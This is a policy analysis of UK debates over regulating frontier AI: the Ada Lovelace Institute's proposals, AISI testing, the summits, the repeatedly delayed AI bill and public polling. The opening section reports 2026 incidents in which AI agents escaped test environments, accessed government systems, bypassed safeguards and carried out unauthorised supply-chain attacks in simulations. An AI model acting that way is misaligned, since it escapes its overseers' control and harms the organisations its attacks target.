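
During 2026 several AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, did things their testers had not authorised. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recorded that agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. In September the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks target the software or suppliers that other organisations depend on. The Institute also published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber test, and in October described changes to the security of its evaluations.

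The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing after the incidents but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

These events support the case for only some of the new powers that the Institute has requested. An agent that escapes during a test can cause harm before the company has asked for permission to release the model, so a rule on pre-market approval would not prevent this. The MPs therefore treated the lack of controls on training, internal use and containment as a separate gap in the law, along with the lack of mandatory incident reporting.

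The incidents fit the Ada Lovelace Institute's case best on reporting. In 2023 it cited a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 96% of whom agreed that AI companies should report safety incidents and near misses to the state. A body without compulsory powers can find worrying behaviour and publish it, as AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows, but it cannot require a developer to respond.

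### The proposal for a dedicated regulator

On 13 July 2026 the Institute called for a dedicated UK regulator for AI developers. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the regulator would be able to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release, and intervene when it identified harm. The Institute praised AISI's technical ability but said it was "disconnected from regulatory action", which left a gap between identifying risks and preventing them.

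In 2024, Davies, Strait and Birtwistle wanted both AISI and sectoral regulators to be able to block releases. The 2026 proposal gives control over release to a new regulator. This appears to move the main enforcement powers away from AISI, whose strength is its technical work. MLex mentions release conditions and intervention but not a power to refuse a release outright. The difference may be small in practice, since a company that could not meet a condition could not launch.

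MLex attributes the report to the Institute and names no individual authors, so Birtwistle's part in it is unconfirmed and the proposal is best treated as the Institute's position. The proposal fits his earlier evidence, in which he called for upstream duties but did not say that AISI should enforce them.

AISI's narrower remit was another reason to look beyond it. When ministers limited the institute to security in February 2025, Birtwistle warned that this risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", as Kore and Dhawan record. AISI no longer works on bias, so the power to block models would do little for job applicants rejected by a biased CV-screening system, but a new regulator could be given responsibility for such harms.

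### AISI's standing as a technical body

A separate regulator also partly addresses an objection from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister. Its paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator because this would threaten its status as a "trusted, independent technical body". The think tank wants AISI to be independent of ministers and to concentrate on the science of evaluation, international standards and support for outside assessors.

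The concern is reasonable because companies may speak more openly to researchers who help them fix a problem than to officials who could use the same information to stop a launch. AISI could struggle to keep its "privileged access" to developers' methods if every conversation might lead to enforcement.

However, the Tony Blair Institute does not oppose legislation. It sets out how a narrow bill on frontier AI safety could work, leaving technical details for later. It disagrees with *Safety first?* mainly about who should hold the powers, and its 2026 proposal brings the two positions closer.

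Giving the powers to a separate regulator does not remove the difficulty entirely. If AISI passed its findings to the regulator, developers might become just as guarded as if AISI held the powers itself. If AISI kept the findings to itself, the regulator would have to repeat the tests, and the gap between finding a risk and preventing it would remain. The power to compel access would help, because the regulator could obtain models and documents without depending on AISI's relationships with developers. But a legal order is less likely to secure the informal explanations that make technical evidence easier to understand.

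### The risk of losing access to new models

The other objection is that developers might keep their models out of the UK. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a UK AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models, and said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a British regulator could refuse them access to the UK market but would find it harder to control what they do in their own countries.

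Davies, Strait and Birtwistle had anticipated part of this. They argued that the UK could make access for testing a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people, but they also wanted the UK to align its rules with those of the EU and the United States.

At the October 2025 hearing, Kiden gave the example of Apple, which had resisted fitting its phones with the USB-C charging socket but did so after the EU made this a condition of sale. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that almost all the major AI companies had signed up to the EU's special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Both examples show that companies will accept regulation to keep a valuable market, but the EU has several times as many consumers as the UK, so companies might not do the same for Britain alone.

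The risk probably varies with the power in question. Companies that already let AISI test their models would lose little if the law required it. A rule that delayed every launch for months would give them a much stronger reason to release their products elsewhere first. It could also push British users towards open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and harder to regulate. The UK could reduce these risks by asking for the same evidence companies already prepare for the EU, but it would then have less freedom to write its own rules.

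## When to legislate: the AI summits and the delayed UK AI bill

A British law on foundation models would work better if other countries had similar rules, which gives ministers a reason to seek international agreement before they legislate. Birtwistle and the Ada Lovelace Institute have argued since 2023 that ministers should legislate first, because international promises achieve little until governments write them into their own laws.

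### The Bletchley Park summit

Rishi Sunak's government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two months earlier, Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, asked ministers to define "AI safety" broadly. They sorted the harms into four groups:

- accidents, such as a self-driving car crash or discrimination in sifting job applications
- misuse, such as generating misinformation with a chatbot
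- supply chain harms, such as poor labour practices and environmental damage
- structural harms, such as the concentration of power in a few companies

They argued that a definition centred on extreme risks would in practice exclude every AI system then in use, including those already causing harm. They also wanted consumer groups, trade unions and organisations from the Global South to take part in the summit and any institutions that followed. Different groups suffer different harms, so a narrow set of attendees could overlook some harms, such as fake pornographic images, which mostly target women.

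The government partly accepted this. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* introduction described safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, and recognised that narrower systems could also be dangerous, but it kept the focus on frontier AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute attended and signed a joint statement with other campaigners and academics on the first day. The Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) called on governments to enforce existing laws first, then add compulsory independent testing, routes to redress and sanctions. It also complained that only a small part of civil society had been invited.

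The main result was the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 governments acknowledged the need for action and agreed to work together. According to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), participants also agreed that frontier models should be tested for safety before and after release. Neither the declaration nor the agreement on testing placed a legal duty on any company.

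On 7 November the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, included nothing on AI. Birtwistle said the UK risked falling behind the US, the EU and other countries taking a tougher line. Research Live's *UK risking being ‘left behind’ on AI regulation without new laws* (2023) quotes him saying "there can be no substitute for legislation" if the government wanted to protect the public and empower regulators. He asked ministers to reconsider the white paper and their data protection bill in light of what they had just agreed at Bletchley. By February 2024 he was warning that further delay could leave the UK "powerless" to prevent AI risks (Thant, 2024).

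### Promises made in Seoul and Paris

The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued in July 2023 that international agreements were unlikely to make AI safer unless domestic law shaped companies' incentives and developers' behaviour. Governments need a national law to fine a company that breaks a promise made at a summit. Davies and Birtwistle accepted voluntary agreements as a first step, as long as governments quickly made them compulsory.

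At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made more specific promises. They said they would publish frameworks explaining which risks they considered intolerable. According to the ministerial statement copied by Streetguide, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The companies would set those thresholds themselves, taking advice from governments "as appropriate". A week before the summit, in the post that Birtwistle co-wrote, the Ada Lovelace Institute had called for statutory powers to replace such voluntary arrangements.

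Events since then support the Institute's claim only in part, because AISI eventually obtained early access to leading models without any new law.

The UK did not sign the final declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. According to The Standard, a government spokesperson said the declaration did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The United States also declined to sign. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes an American shift towards leaving AI largely unregulated, and quotes Vice-President JD Vance's warning that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. Birtwistle's 2023 warning about falling behind the US was by then much less persuasive, though the comparison with the EU still held.

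### Labour's promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July repeated the aim but did not name an AI bill. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* contrasts Labour's position with that of the Conservatives, who had said they might consider binding measures but had no short-term plans for any. On 26 July Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government remained committed to AI legislation, according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025).

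The Institute's director, Gaia Marcus, welcomed the promise and asked for a bill early in the Parliament. She called regulation of the most advanced models "only the first step" (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) and wanted later legislation to cover police use of live facial recognition and the use of AI in the public sector and the workplace.

The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, made 50 recommendations. Birtwistle later told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the plan had significant ambitions for increasing the use of AI, but included little action on its risks and did not mention human rights. In 2026 the government said it had delivered 38 of the recommendations, but Leca points out in *Flexible or fragmented?* that there was still no AI bill before Parliament.

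Ministers first planned a short bill requiring companies to submit their models to AISI. *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (Song, 2025) reports that they postponed it in favour of a more far-reaching law that would also cover copyright. In July 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told peers that the government was now considering a cross-sector bill. He agreed that the issue was urgent but said it would be "very wrong to try to rush this", according to Hansard, and promised a consultation first. In early September he said only that the consultation would not begin that month, according to Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025).

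The Institute used the delay to publish five tests for the bill. According to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), they include:

- who decides what "safe AI" means
- how the government could know whether a system is safe to deploy
- what powers regulators would have to intervene

A bill that only put AISI's voluntary testing on a legal footing, as ministers had once planned, would give regulators no new powers to intervene, so it would presumably fail.

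That autumn the Institute forecast that draft legislation could appear as early as April or May 2026, provided the consultation began in late October. MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026* attributes the forecast to the Institute and doesn't name an individual. Birtwistle sounded less hopeful on 29 October, when he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the consultation was rumoured to have slipped into the new year. He also expected the bill to be too narrow to manage the effects of existing systems such as ChatGPT, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". That scope is hard to reconcile with Vallance's description of a bill that would apply across sectors, and no draft had been published to show which was right.

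Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" in early December 2025, according to Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*. Jones noted that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill. The Institute's forecast was wrong, although it had depended on a consultation that was already running late.

The government did propose some narrower laws. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) highlights a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would allow sandboxes across the economy, including for AI, and a Police Reform Bill with a new legal framework for facial recognition. The Police Reform Bill meets one of the Institute's long-standing requests, at least in principle. It also suggests that ministers are more willing to legislate on a particular use of AI than on the companies that develop the models.

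### Birtwistle's answer on uncertainty

At the Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing in October 2025, Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked whether it was better to regulate under uncertainty or to wait and risk "missing the boat". Birtwistle said he did not accept the premise "that we do not know enough about AI to regulate".

He said there was little reasonable doubt about the existence or causes of problems such as discrimination by automated systems, which researchers have studied for years. He accepted that extreme risks to critical infrastructure, and wider effects such as AI's impact on the climate, are less well understood. But some of these are plausible and could be very serious, so he thought it sensible to prepare for them.

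Birtwistle also objected to treating the choice as one between no rules and a heavy rulebook that "squashes innovation". He suggested three ways to begin:

- "no regrets" requirements that any future system would need, such as transparency from the largest companies
- a framework law that creates institutions and lets them write detailed standards later, as the Automated Vehicles Act does for self-driving vehicles
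- reserve powers to remove products from the UK market

Transparency duties look like the easiest of these to justify under uncertainty, because they would give lawmakers some of the evidence they lack. A framework law could also adapt as the technology changes, but Parliament would have to pass it without seeing the most important rules. The comparison with self-driving vehicles is imperfect too, because people broadly agree on what safe driving looks like, whereas the Institute's own tests for the bill include the question of who should decide what "safe AI" means.

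His point about known risks also doesn't establish which legal duty would best prevent a given problem, such as biased recruitment software, even when there is good evidence that the problem exists. Still, under his proposals, Parliament would decide fairly little at the start, much as it would under the narrow bill that the Tony Blair Institute outlined.

### Public opinion

Birtwistle told the committee that another reason for urgency was the growing gap between the government's ambitions for AI and the public's trust in it. He said 72% of people had named regulation as "the number one thing" that would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten percentage points in two years.

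Birtwistle's figure is right, but he described it too strongly. According to Parker, an associate director at the Institute, 72% of respondents to its 2024 survey said that laws and regulation would increase their comfort with AI, compared with 62% in 2022/3. That does not mean 72% ranked regulation above everything else. Birtwistle may have meant that regulation was the most popular answer, since he later told the committee that information about AI decisions came next.

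The Institute then polled 1,928 UK adults about regulation in late 2025. Parker reports that 89% agreed companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Mandatory safety testing had the support of 82%, and 85% thought the government or regulators should be able to remove harmful tools from public access. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if this meant lighter rules.

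These are large majorities, and the questions did include a downside. But "slows things down" is vague, and people might answer differently if the delay affected a medical tool they needed. The Institute also campaigns for the powers it asked about. The polls are good evidence that a law would be popular, but they cannot show whether Parliament should pass it now or in two years.

### The case for waiting

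Sarah Kiden, who gave evidence beside Birtwistle, repeated Professor Missy Cummings's remark that "sometimes it is good to be second". A country that waits can see which of its neighbours' rules work and avoid copying their mistakes. Recent events in the EU make this argument more persuasive, because if the UK had copied the EU's AI Act in 2024, it might now be rewriting its own law. Parker described EU proposals to simplify its data and AI laws as a threat to hard-won rights, but they also suggest that the EU had doubts about its own rules. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

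Waiting has drawbacks, however, and does not automatically produce useful evidence. Kiden told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about reports of people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and said this might be a reason to consider regulation. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster on the same panel, was unsure that the UK could learn much from other countries and wanted it to explore the question "carefully and urgently".

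It is harder to judge how much legislation would hold back innovation. Lord Harper, a Conservative, told the Lords in June 2026 that AI could be one of the biggest drivers of growth. He wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles. He feared a repeat of the Online Safety Act, with Parliament still discussing the legislation seven years later while the technology moved on. Parker argues that a lack of rules can also hold back adoption. She cites family doctors who see weak oversight as a barrier to using AI, and insurers who want to exclude AI risks from company policies. These examples show that uncertainty puts some users off, but not whether the gain in adoption from regulation would outweigh the burden on developers.

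In the same debate Harper asked why the government had dropped its commitment to legislate. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that sectoral regulators understand its uses, the risks to consumers and the state of competition in their industries. According to the debate record on Parallel Parliament (2026), she added that laws such as the Online Safety Act and the GDPR already cover some uses of AI. The government had written to 19 regulators in January, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI.

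In her reply, Lloyd did not explain what happened to Labour's manifesto promise about the companies that build the most powerful models. She said only that "most" AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Her best evidence on the models themselves was AISI's testing of more than 30 of them. She said Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of AISI's findings, which suggests voluntary testing has prevented at least some harm.

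The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, offered a weaker argument that autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that the UK had effectively banned "superintelligence", meaning AI that could surpass or escape human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from copyright owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Limits on training in Britain also do not address the safety of models that companies train abroad and sell to British users.

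### Burnham's plan for an international agreement

Andy Burnham's government has continued to put international principles first. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the UK's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

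- AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. The announcement included a promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but did not mention a dedicated AI bill. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for immediate action in the UK.

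Incident reporting and independent checks are close to what the Institute has requested since 2023, but Burnham asked companies to be transparent and did not say the law would require them to be. The plan also depends on other governments. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the UK can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China to take part. If either refused, the UK could be left without an effective agreement or a law of its own.

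Neither Birtwistle nor the Institute appears to have responded publicly by early December. Before Bletchley, though, Davies and Birtwistle had asked for voluntary commitments to come with "a clear roadmap towards formal legal requirements", and Burnham's announcement did not include such a roadmap.
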